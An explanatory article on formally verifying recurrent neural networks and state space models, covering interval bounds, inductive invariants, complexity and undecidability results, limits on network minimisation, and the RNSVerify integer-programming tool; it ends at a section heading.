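# Verifying recurrent neural networks, and whether verification can make them smaller

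## What is a recurrent network, and what does it mean to verify one?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds stored values from each step into the next. Engineers use these networks for ordered data. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) lists language processing, speech recognition, financial forecasting and trajectory prediction for autonomous systems as applications. To verify a network is to prove mathematically that no input from a stated set produces a forbidden output. Researchers built most verification tools for feed-forward networks, which store nothing between inputs. In those networks, a verifier can also prove that certain neurons don't affect the output, so an engineer can delete them. The values that a recurrent network stores between steps complicate both verification and the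 removal of neurons.

### Neurons, layers and memory

A neural network is built from neurons. Each neuron multiplies its input numbers by constants called weights, adds the products and another constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The most common activation function in verification work is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph has two straight pieces that meet in a corner at zero, and much of the difficulty of verifying ReLU networks comes from that corner.

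In a feed-forward network the neurons stand in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, give a tiny one with a single input $x$, two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output) and a single output $y$. It computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

An input of 4 gives 4, and an input of −10 gives 20. Each output depends only on the current input, however many times the network has run.

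A recurrent network adds one term to the weighted sum. Write $x_t$ for the input at time step $t$ and $h_t$ for the hidden state, the vector of values that the network carries from one time step to the next. Then

$$h_t = f(W x_t + H h_{t-1} + b), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

The matrix $W$ holds the weights on the input, $H$ holds the weights on the stored values, $b$ is the bias vector, and the activation function $f$ applies to each entry separately. All four are the same at every step. Any entry of the old state can influence any neuron in the layer through $H$.

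Jacoby and colleagues illustrate the update with a network that has one neuron, two weights of 1 and no bias, so that $v_t = \max(0, v_{t-1} + x_t)$. The output is $v_t$. For the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1, −3, the network runs as follows.

| Time step | Input | Stored value | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

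At step 4 the sum is negative, so ReLU replaces it with zero and nothing remains of the earlier inputs. The order of the inputs also matters, since the same four numbers in ascending order give 0, 0, 0.5, 2.

### Gated cells and state space models

The plain update rewrites the whole state at every step. The long short-term memory cell, or LSTM, regulates how much it rewrites. It carries a cell state $c_t$ alongside the hidden state $h_t$, and from the current input and the previous hidden state it computes three gates: a forget gate $f_t$, an input gate $i_t$ and an output gate $o_t$. The gates take values between 0 and 1, because their activation function is the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. New content $g_t$ comes from the function tanh, which has a similar S shape and runs from −1 to 1. The update is

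$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If a forget gate is close to 1 and the matching input gate close to 0, that entry of the cell state passes through almost unchanged, possibly for many steps. For a verifier the cell is awkward. Sigmoid and tanh have no straight pieces, the gates multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and each extra time step, as Lin and Hong observe, brings four more gate functions to approximate.

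State space models, the recurrent design in some current language models, go the other way and drop the activation function from the state update. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update of Mamba-2, a widely used layer of this kind, as

$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \gamma_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t.$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state remains. The layer computes $\alpha_t$, $\gamma_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current token (a word or piece of a word), so it can keep the state through one token and nearly erase it at the next. None of these coefficients depends on $h_{t-1}$, so once the layer's inputs are fixed, the new state is a linear function of the old one, unlike in an LSTM. The model still uses nonlinear functions to compute the coefficients from the token and to process the layer's output. *The Computational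 Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) describes formal verification of these models as largely unexplored.

A fixed-size state is attractive because its memory use stays constant as the text gets longer. A transformer, the standard language-model design, compares tokens using a mechanism called attention, and its memory use grows with the length of the text. Several companies now mix the two designs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an open language model with 550 billion parameters that combines Mamba layers with attention layers, and IBM's *Hybrid thinking* puts the share of state space layers in its Granite hybrids at more than two thirds. The dimensions NVIDIA lists (256 heads of size 64, with a state dimension of 128) imply that the state of one Mamba layer holds about 2.1 million numbers. By comparison, the state of the largest plain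 recurrent network in Lin and Hong's 2026 experiments holds 128 numbers.

### The verification query

Nobody can define a correct translation or a correct voice identification precisely enough for a proof. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, concludes that verification has to aim at narrower properties that people can state exactly. For example, a robot controller should never exceed a speed limit, or a collision-avoidance network should turn an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left.

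For a recurrent network, Jacoby and colleagues express such a property as a verification query with four parts: the network, an input condition, an output condition and a horizon, which is the number of time steps the property must hold for. The input condition describes the allowed inputs, but the output condition describes the *forbidden* outputs. The query is satisfiable if some allowed input sequence leads to a forbidden output within the horizon, and that sequence is a counterexample to the property. Otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the field's annual tool competition follows the same convention.

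One possible claim about the feed-forward example is that $y$ stays below 20 whenever $x$ is at most 5. To check this claim, we query for an $x \le 5$ with $y \ge 20$. The query is satisfiable because $x = -10$ gives $y = 20$, so the claim is false.

Suppose every input to the one-neuron recurrent network is between −3 and 3, the horizon is 5, and any output of 16 or more is forbidden. Each step adds at most 3 to the stored value, so after five steps it is at most 15, and the query is unsatisfiable. This proof covers only five steps. With a horizon of 6, the query is satisfiable because six inputs of 3 give 18.

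### How a verifier reaches an answer

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. A program that tries a thousand random sequences and reports "proved" when none fails is unsound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but incomplete, and it has no practical use.

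Interval bounds are the simplest sound method. The verifier starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer, so one pass covers infinitely many inputs. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) includes a theorem that this procedure is sound. In the feed-forward example with $x$ between −3 and 5, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies in [0, 5] and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ in [0, 3], so $y$ lies between 0 and 5 + 2·3 = 11, which proves $y < 12$.

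Interval arithmetic doesn't prove $y < 10$, although it is true: the maximum is 6, at $x = -3$. An output of 11 would require $x = 5$ for one neuron and $x = -3$ for the other at once, but interval arithmetic doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same $x$. The method is therefore incomplete, so a failed attempt leaves the property undecided.

The looseness comes from unstable neurons. A ReLU neuron is unstable if its input can be both negative and positive under the inputs considered. Lin and Hong call such neurons "cross-zero" and give an example whose input ranges from −0.04 to 0.09. If the range were 0.01 to 0.09, ReLU would just copy its input, and the verifier could treat the neuron as a linear function without any loss of precision. In the feed-forward example, both hidden neurons are unstable. The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem at zero. For $x$ between −3 and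 0, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is always 0, and $y$ lies in [0, 6]. For $x$ between 0 and 5, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is always 0, and $y$ lies in [0, 5]. The maximum of $y$ is therefore exactly 6, which proves that $y < 10$.

Branch and bound splits a problem into cases and bounds each one. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* uses it as its example of a complete method. Its drawback is that $k$ unstable neurons can produce up to $2^k$ cases, which is about a billion for thirty neurons.

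Interval bounds also settle the one-neuron recurrent query, with ranges that grow from [0, 3] at the first step to [0, 15] at the fifth. But that takes one calculation per time step. An inductive invariant can cover all steps with a single argument. It is a condition that holds in the initial state and, if it holds at one step, holds at the next; the idea comes from proofs about loops in ordinary programs. For the one-neuron network with inputs between −3 and 3, the condition $v_t \le 3t$ is an inductive invariant:

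- At the start, $v_0 = 0$, and $0 \le 3 \cdot 0$.
- If $v_{t-1} \le 3(t-1)$, then $v_t \le \max(0,\ 3(t-1) + 3) = 3t$.

These two checks prove the bound for every $t$, and at $t = 5$ it gives 15 again.

A condition can be true of every state the network reaches within the horizon and still not be inductive. The bound $v_t \le 15$ is true at each of the first five steps, but its being true at one step does not guarantee that it is true at the next, since a stored value of 15 and an input of 3 give 18. Jacoby and colleagues built a tool that infers invariants automatically, as an alternative to unrolling, which copies the network once per time step.

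### Local robustness, and what a proof adds to a test

Most experiments on recurrent networks test local robustness. Albarghouthi says robustness is the most-studied property of neural networks, partly because it can be stated without knowing much about the task. A network is locally robust at a sample if it assigns the same class to that sample and to every input within a chosen small distance of it. When the input is a sequence, the disturbance may differ from step to step, as long as each step stays within the chosen distance of the original. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a speech-recognition LSTM and a recording of the word "stop". Its tool, PROVER, proves that the LSTM classifies the recording correctly under every allowed disturbance.

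What a robustness experiment proves depends on its query. The networks of Jacoby and colleagues assign a voice to one of 20 speakers. Each of the 40 input numbers may change by at most 0.01 at each step, and the query is whether the runner-up's score can reach the leader's by the last step. An unsatisfiable answer means that it can't, but the other 18 speakers remain unchecked. Lin and Hong use a stricter test, in which the lowest possible score of the original class must exceed the highest possible score of every other class.

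Even then, the guarantee is only that the network's answer stays the same for inputs near one sample, not that the answer is correct. Lin and Hong ran their method on the first 50 samples of each dataset without checking whether the network had classified them correctly, so some of the certificates may apply to wrong answers.

Testing local robustness by disturbing the sample many times can miss counterexamples. Suppose the one-neuron network takes inputs between −3 and 3, the horizon is 6, and the property forbids outputs of 16 or more. Counterexamples exist, but the six inputs must sum to at least 16 out of a possible 18. If a tester draws each input uniformly at random, that happens in one sequence out of 524,880, so ten thousand tests would miss it about 98% of the time. A search that pushes each input in the direction that raises the output would find a counterexample at once. But when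 such a search fails on a large network, nobody knows whether the property holds or the search missed a counterexample. If a sound verifier returns "unsatisfiable", the property holds for every input in the stated set.

Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but a network in use computes with rounded numbers, so a property that holds by only a millionth may fail when the network runs. In the five-step example, a bound of 15 against a limit of 16 leaves ample room for rounding. Ladner and colleagues describe how verdicts near the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. The 2026 competition therefore accepts a counterexample only if its input meets the input condition exactly. If the output misses the output condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. A correct verdict earns 10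 points and a wrong one loses 150.

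## Why does memory make verification harder?

The one-neuron network stores a single number, and a few additions are enough to answer any query about it. Larger recurrent networks are much harder to verify, for largely unrelated reasons. Some of the difficulty comes from the number of neurons, and some from how a verifier approximates them. If sequences can have any length, no algorithm can answer every query, so better tools can't remove all of the difficulty.

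### Unrolling multiplies the neurons

Unrolling turns a recurrent network into an equivalent feed-forward network, which existing verifiers accept. For a network with $n$ stored values and $t$ time steps, Jacoby and colleagues count $(t-1) \cdot n$ extra neurons, so 10 ReLU neurons over 20 steps become 200. They note that real applications can involve hundreds of steps.

In the worst case, verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, rather than in proportion to it. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired flaws in the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if a computer can also translate every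 other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The obvious certificate for a satisfiable query is a counterexample. The original proof used one without showing that a counterexample with a short description always exists, although real numbers can need any number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a certificate that lists which straight piece each ReLU neuron is on. Fixing those pieces makes the whole network linear, so the query becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. It also follows that a satisfiable query always has a short counterexample.

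The hardness half of the proof translates instances of a logic puzzle called 3SAT into networks. Each clause in the puzzle has a form like "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. One ReLU is enough to evaluate a clause. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each 0 or 1, then $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \varepsilon - 1)$ for each variable, which for a small $\varepsilon$ equals $\varepsilon$ only if $x$ is exactly 0 or exactly 1. A query that requires every clause to evaluate to 1 and every such sum to equal $\varepsilon$ is satisfiable exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer is enough for this hardness.

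They also show that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed constant, however many inputs the network has. The earlier conference version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), identifies the number of ReLU neurons as the parameter that makes the problem hard. Unfortunately, unrolling multiplies this number. If all ten neurons in the example are unstable at every step, branch and bound has at most 1,024 cases to check for one step, but up to $2^{200}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, for 20 steps.

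An unrolled network can be hard to verify even though its copies are all identical. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a ReLU network $N$ that takes four numbers and returns four numbers, with at most four neurons in each layer but possibly many layers. The network runs repeatedly on its own output, $x_{k+1} = N(x_k)$, and receives no other input. The paper proves that deciding whether some starting point in one box reaches another box within $T$ steps is NP-complete. No algorithm can therefore use the repetition to solve every case in polynomial time, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time.

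All of this concerns the worst case. A particular trained network may be much easier to verify, because branch and bound doesn't have to split any neurons if the bounds already settle the query.

### Approximation errors feed back

A verifier uses bounds to avoid splitting, and in a recurrent network it computes each step's bounds from those of the previous step. The bounds can grow without limit even when the influence of past steps on the network steadily fades.

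Consider two neurons with the recurrent weights

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the bias vector $(-1, 5)$, with every input equal to zero. The state $(5, 5)$ maps to itself, because $0.6 \cdot 5 + 0.6 \cdot 5 - 1 = 5$ and $-0.6 \cdot 5 + 0.6 \cdot 5 + 5 = 5$. Suppose that earlier inputs have left some uncertainty, so that each entry of the current state lies within 0.1 of 5.

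Near $(5, 5)$ both ReLUs copy their inputs, so if two states differ by a vector $d$, their successors differ by $Hd$. Multiplying by $H$ rotates $d$ by 45 degrees and shrinks its length by a factor of $\sqrt{0.72} \approx 0.849$. The starting states farthest from the centre of the square are its corners, about 0.141 away. After 20 steps, that distance has shrunk to 0.0053.

Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately. If each entry of the state can be off by $r$, each new sum can be off by $0.6r + 0.6r = 1.2r$, so the interval radius grows by 20 percent per step while the true difference shrinks by 15 percent.

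| Steps | Interval radius | Largest true distance from (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 3.83 | 0.0053 |

The possible states form a square, which each step shrinks and turns by 45 degrees. Intervals can only describe an upright square, so the verifier replaces the tilted square with the smallest upright one that contains it, whose sides are $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. This happens at every step, so after 20 steps the verifier's square is $(\sqrt{2})^{20} = 1{,}024$ times as wide as the true one.

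The verifier can treat both neurons as stable until step 22, when the radius reaches 5.5 and the computed range of each neuron's input extends below zero. From then on it has to treat them as unstable, although their true inputs never move more than 0.15 away from 5.

Methods that track how the neurons depend on one another avoid this error, but they still lose precision at neurons that really are unstable. There they replace ReLU with a linear relaxation, a pair of linear functions that bound it from below and above. For an input between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, Lin and Hong use two parallel lines with slope $u/(u-l)$. The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper one lies $-lu/(u-l)$ above it. On their example range of −0.04 to 0.09, the gap is about 0.028. On a symmetric range from $-r$ to $r$, the gap is $r/2$, so it grows with the range.

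That gap becomes uncertainty in the stored value. This uncertainty can widen the ranges at the next step, which widens the next gaps too. Deep feed-forward networks also accumulate errors from layer to layer, but a recurrent network applies the same matrix $H$ each time, so if $H$ amplifies errors in some direction, it does so at every step. Lin and Hong note that an error at the first step does more harm than one at the last, because it passes through every later update. The usual result is that the verifier can't certify an input that is in fact robust.

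### The same neuron behaves differently at different steps

Even with perfect bounds, the verifier would have to solve a different problem at each step. The weights stay the same, but the set of possible states changes, so a neuron that is stable at one step may be unstable at another.

A two-neuron example shows how memory can make a neuron unstable. The first neuron adds up the inputs, $a_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_{t-1} + x_t)$, starting from $a_0 = 0$, with every input between 0 and 1. The second is $b_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_{t-1} - 3.5)$. At step $t$, the stored sum $a_{t-1}$ can be anything from 0 to $t-1$, so the second neuron's input ranges from −3.5 to $t - 4.5$. Through step 4 this range is entirely negative, so $b_t$ is always zero. At step 5 the range is −3.5 to 0.5, and the neuron becomes unstable because its input can be negative or positive. These ranges are exact, so a more precise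 method would also find that the neuron becomes unstable at step 5.

A proof about the first step therefore does not apply to the fifth, which matters for making networks smaller. An engineer could delete the first four copies of $b$ from the unrolled version, which has a separate copy for each step, but the recurrent network uses the same $b$ at every step.

*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) gives a more dramatic example, a three-neuron network that predicts the next symbol in strings made only of the letter *a*. It assigns nearly all its probability to the string of exactly 100 letters. One neuron counts the steps. The other two output zero for about the first hundred steps and then switch on, which ends the string. A verifier with a horizon of 50 steps could prove that both neurons output zero at every step within that horizon,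 but deleting them would leave a network that keeps predicting another *a*.

### Gates multiply uncertain quantities

A verifier can split a ReLU network into enough cases that the network is linear in each one. In an LSTM, the product of a gate and a stored value stays nonlinear however finely the verifier divides their ranges, so splitting reduces the approximation error but doesn't remove it.

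Bounding the two factors separately can also go badly wrong. Suppose the input gate of an LSTM cell uses the same weights and bias as the forget gate with the opposite sign. Since the sigmoid of $-z$ is 1 minus the sigmoid of $z$, the input gate equals $1 - f_t$, and the update becomes

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + (1 - f_t)\, g_t.$$

This is a weighted average of the old value and a number between −1 and 1, so if the cell starts at zero, its value stays between −1 and 1. If the forget gate can vary between 0.2 and 0.8, interval arithmetic allows both weights to be 0.8 at once, although they always sum to 1. The resulting bound on the size of $c_t$ is 0.8 after one step, 1.44 after two and 1.95 after three, and it approaches 4.

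Sigmoid and tanh make verification harder even without the multiplication. Bournez and colleagues note that for activations like tanh, whether exact verification is possible depends on contested mathematical hypotheses. The standard workaround is to allow a tolerance $\delta$. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within $\delta$ of the target region and "no" if none comes within $2\delta$, and either answer is acceptable in between. Bournez and colleagues prove that this version is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and most other common activations, even with six neurons per layer.

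Many state space models still multiply two quantities that depend on the input. The linear update of a Mamba-2 layer helps only when the input is fixed. A verifier considers a set of inputs, and both the factor $\alpha_t$ and the state $h_{t-1}$ vary across that set.

### Some recurrent networks can run any program

All the difficulties so far concern the amount of computation or precision. If there is no limit on the sequence length, some questions have no general solution, because a recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with finitely many control states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Alan Turing proved that whether such a machine ever halts is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every machine.

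Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, built the simulation from neurons with rational weights. Their activation function clips its input to between 0 and 1, which two ReLUs can also do: $\mathrm{clip}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$. The main difficulty is storing the tape, because a fixed number of neurons has to hold a text of any length.

They cut the tape at the head and treat each half as a stack, where only the top symbol is accessible. A number $q$ stores each stack as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. For example, a stack with 1 on top and 0 below it becomes $q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125$. Every stack operation is then simple arithmetic on $q$.

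| Operation | Formula | Result for $q = 0.8125$ |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | $\mathrm{clip}(4q - 2)$ | 1 |
| Check that the stack isn't empty | $\mathrm{clip}(4q)$ | 1 |
| Remove the top symbol $s$ | $4q - 2s - 1$ | 0.25 |
| Add a symbol $s$ on top | $q/4 + (2s+1)/4$ | 0.453125 if $s = 0$ |

In ordinary binary, 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, so two different stacks could have the same code, and reading the first digit would require a function that jumps. ReLU networks can't compute such a function because they compute only continuous ones. With the base-4 digits 1 and 3, every stack with 0 on top has a code between 1/4 and 1/2, and every stack with 1 on top has a code between 3/4 and 1. A continuous function can read the top digit by rising from 0 to 1 in the gap between these ranges.

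The network must also choose between operations without multiplying, and large negative numbers make that possible. Let $c$ be 1 if the machine should remove the top symbol and 0 if it should leave the stack alone. The new value is

$$\mathrm{clip}(4q - 2s + 3c - 4) + \mathrm{clip}(q - c).$$

If $c = 1$, the second term is zero and the first equals $4q - 2s - 1$. If $c = 0$, the first term is zero and the second equals $q$.

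Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that 1,058 neurons are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program. Chen and colleagues report that the 1995 version needed 886 neurons and simulated one machine step per time step.

One neuron in the construction stays at 0 until the machine halts and then becomes 1. If a 1 from that neuron is the forbidden output and there is no horizon, the query is satisfiable exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that answered all such queries would therefore solve the halting problem. Running the network long enough will reveal a halt, but no general method can confirm, for every machine that never halts, that it never will.

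Undecidability rules out only a method that works for all networks. The invariant $v_t \le 3t$, for example, still holds at every time step of the one-neuron network. But every verifier for sequences of any length fails on some networks, by giving a wrong answer, reporting "unknown" or never stopping.

One gap remained between this result and practical verification, because a verifier considers every starting point in a box, while valid tape codes are isolated points within it. An invalid starting point might trigger the forbidden output even if the machine never halts. A preliminary layer cannot turn every point into a valid code, because a continuous function from a box into the set of valid codes must be constant. The network of Bournez and colleagues instead detects invalid codes as it runs. Its first two numbers hold the tape and the control state, the third is working space, and the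 fourth becomes positive and stays positive if the simulation reads an invalid digit. The target box requires the fourth number to be zero. Bournez and colleagues use this to prove that the problem is undecidable for ordinary boxes and layers of four neurons.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) applies the same limit to agents controlled by a recurrent network. No algorithm can decide, for every such agent, whether its behaviour over time satisfies a given temporal logic formula. The paper also identifies an error in an earlier proof for agents without memory, which relied on building a step function from ReLUs. ReLU is continuous, so no finite combination of that kind can produce a jump.

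### No algorithm can find the smallest equivalent network

Chen and colleagues extend the argument to a question that matters for shrinking networks. They study single-layer ReLU networks for language, with rational weights and exact arithmetic. At each step, the network reads a symbol and computes a probability for every possible next symbol, including a marker that ends the string. Unlike Siegelmann and Sontag's network, which can continue computing after its input ends, these networks stop after the last symbol, which might have made them easier to analyse.

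Two networks are equivalent if they assign the same probability to every string, however long. To show that equivalence is undecidable, the paper builds a network that simulates a Turing machine while reading a string of identical letters. While the machine runs, the network gives the end marker a probability of 1/2. At the step where it halts, that probability rises to $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73. A trivial second network always gives the end marker a probability of 1/2, so the two networks are equivalent exactly when the machine never halts.

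Minimisation means deciding whether an equivalent network exists with at most a given number of hidden neurons. The same construction shows that this is undecidable, even when that number is zero. If the machine never halts, the output is always 1/2 and the network needs no hidden neurons. If the machine halts, the network needs at least one. By comparison, computers can minimise deterministic finite automata, an older type of sequence model with finitely many states, in little more than linear time.

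Because of this limit, no algorithm can always find the smallest network equivalent to a given recurrent network. A verifier can still prove that a particular neuron can be removed from a particular network, as long as it is allowed to miss other removable neurons.

### State space models are simpler to run but still undecidable

Alsmann and Lange study whether some input sequence leads a state space model to a chosen output, a problem they call satisfiability. The problem is undecidable with exact arithmetic and sequences of any length, even for time-invariant models, which multiply the state by the same matrix at every step.

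In the proof, the input sequence describes a complete run of a simple machine with two counters, and the model only checks it. The first layer keeps the counters by adding 1 or −1 at each step. The second recovers the machine's previous control state with the update $h_t = \tfrac14 h_{t-1} + x_t$, which again uses base 4, and a small feed-forward network checks that each move is legal. The third layer adds up the violations. The model accepts only if that total is zero and the machine has reached its final state. An accepted sequence therefore exists exactly when the machine halts.

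Checking a run takes much less computing power than producing one. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that Mamba models with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of constant depth can handle. This limit doesn't seem to make verification easier, because Alsmann and Lange's construction has only three layers and seems to fit within it. The construction needs only enough bits of precision to write down the counters, and that number grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

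### Bounded length or fixed precision makes the questions decidable

The undecidability proofs assume sequences of unlimited length and numbers whose precision can grow without limit. No physical computer can provide unlimited precision. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for 26 digits in base 4, so it could store only 26 symbols of the simulated tape.

With a limit on sequence length, the difficulty of verification depends on whether the query gives that limit in unary or binary. In unary, a limit of one million takes a million marks, so the query is already as long as the computation. In binary it takes 20 digits, so a short query can describe a very long computation. With $b$ bits per number, a state space model with $L$ layers of dimension $d$ has at most $2^{Ldb}$ combined states. On a long enough sequence some state must occur twice, and cutting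 out the part between the two occurrences doesn't change the result. Alsmann and Lange conclude that if the model accepts any sequence, it accepts one of length at most $2^{2Ldb}$.

The table compares their results with those of Bournez and colleagues for repeated ReLU networks. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, possibly in exponential time. NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. "Gated" here means that the model's multiplier depends on the input.

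| Restriction | Repeated ReLU network | Gated state space model | Time-invariant state space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Length limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit in binary | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP | NP-hard, in NEXP |
| Fixed precision, bits in unary | – | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard, in PSPACE |

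The lower bounds on verification difficulty are higher for gated models because the proof for these models multiplies the state by a factor that depends on the input. Alsmann and Lange leave open whether time-invariant models are easier to verify or whether a better proof would raise their lower bounds to match.

Fixed precision also makes equivalence decidable, since an algorithm can run two finite-state networks side by side and search all reachable pairs of states for a difference. Minimisation is then decidable too, because there are only finitely many smaller networks to test. Neither search is feasible in practice, since even a state of 128 numbers at 32 bits each has $2^{4096}$ possible values.

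## What can be proved for a fixed number of time steps?

When the number of time steps is fixed, a complete verifier can answer any query about the unrolled network, given enough time. In practice, approximate methods handle larger networks and longer sequences than exact ones, but they fail to prove some true properties.

### Exact answers from integer programming

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) introduced the tool RNSVerify in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. They knew of no earlier method for verifying recurrent networks. RNSVerify checks a closed loop, in which a recurrent network observes an environment and acts on it, and the action changes what the network observes next. In a robustness query, by contrast, the inputs at different steps can vary independently.

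A feed-forward network takes all its inputs at the start, but an unrolled recurrent network doesn't need the fifth input until the fifth step. Its layers therefore have to carry each input forward until it is needed, and RNSVerify has two ways to do this. "Input on start" multiplies every input by the weight matrix $W$ in the first layer and carries the products. "Input on demand" carries the raw inputs and multiplies each one by $W$ at its step. In both cases the carried values have to bypass the ReLU, which would replace negative ones with zero.

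The two versions compute the same outputs but differ in size. Each waiting input takes up one place per hidden neuron under input on start, and one place per input number under input on demand. The network that Akintunde and colleagues tested has 16 hidden neurons and two input numbers, so input on demand is much smaller. For a network with more input numbers than hidden neurons, input on start would be smaller.

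RNSVerify then translates the query into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Weighted sums are already linear, but a ReLU needs a switch. Suppose a neuron's sum $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. A standard way to encode $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ uses a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-\delta).$$

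If $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $y = z$. If $\delta = 0$, the first and third force $y = 0$, and the second then requires $z \le 0$. A stable neuron does not need $\delta$. The program also contains linear constraints for the environment and for the negation of the property. Any solution describes a run that violates the property, and if no solution exists, the property holds.

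The tool accepts two kinds of temporal property. One states that a condition $C$ holds after exactly $k$ steps, for example that a cart is within 10 units of the start of its track after five steps. The other states that $C_2$ becomes true within $k$ steps and that $C_1$ holds until then. To check the second kind, RNSVerify works forward and keeps only the runs in which $C_2$ has not yet been true. The property fails if one of these runs violates $C_1$ or is still left after step $k$. Otherwise it holds. Conditions can combine comparisons with "or" but not with "and", because the tool has to negate them. Negating "A or B" gives a longer list of constraints, "not A and not B", but negating "A and B" gives a choice between alternatives.

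Akintunde and colleagues trained an agent to keep a simulated pendulum upright by pushing it with a force of −1 or 1 at each step. The pendulum starts up to $\pi/64$ radians (about 2.8 degrees) to the right of vertical, and it may already be falling further right. The query is whether the pendulum can be more than $\varepsilon$ to the left of vertical after $n$ steps. RNSVerify decided all 32 queries, which covered four values of $\varepsilon$ and one to eight steps. For $\varepsilon = \pi/70$ and three steps, RNSVerify found a failure. The pendulum started at rest and exactly upright, and the agent kept applying a force of −1 until the pendulum was 0.046 radians to the left, just over the limit.

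| Steps | Variables, input on start | Variables, input on demand | Slowest query, input on start | Slowest query, input on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 | 0.07 s | 0.01 s |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 7.2 s | 5.4 s |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 208 s | 32 s |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693 s | 0.7 s |

The programs grow faster than the number of steps because the agent acts at every step, and for each action the procedure adds a new unrolled network that is longer than the one before.

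The time in the last column probably drops from 32 seconds to 0.7 seconds because the solver found a counterexample at eight steps, not because eight steps are easier to verify than seven. A solver can stop at the first counterexample, but to prove a property it has to rule out all of them. At three steps, the query with the counterexample described above took 0.13 seconds, and the query for $\varepsilon = \pi/50$ took 6.1 seconds. Akintunde and colleagues conclude that the tool scales well with the number of steps, but a single network with 16 neurons is weak evidence for that.

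The proofs are also about a simplified pendulum. RNSVerify needs linear constraints, so Akintunde and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with a ReLU network that approximates them. To extend a guarantee to the original simulation, someone would have to bound the approximation error and add it to the query.

### Star sets

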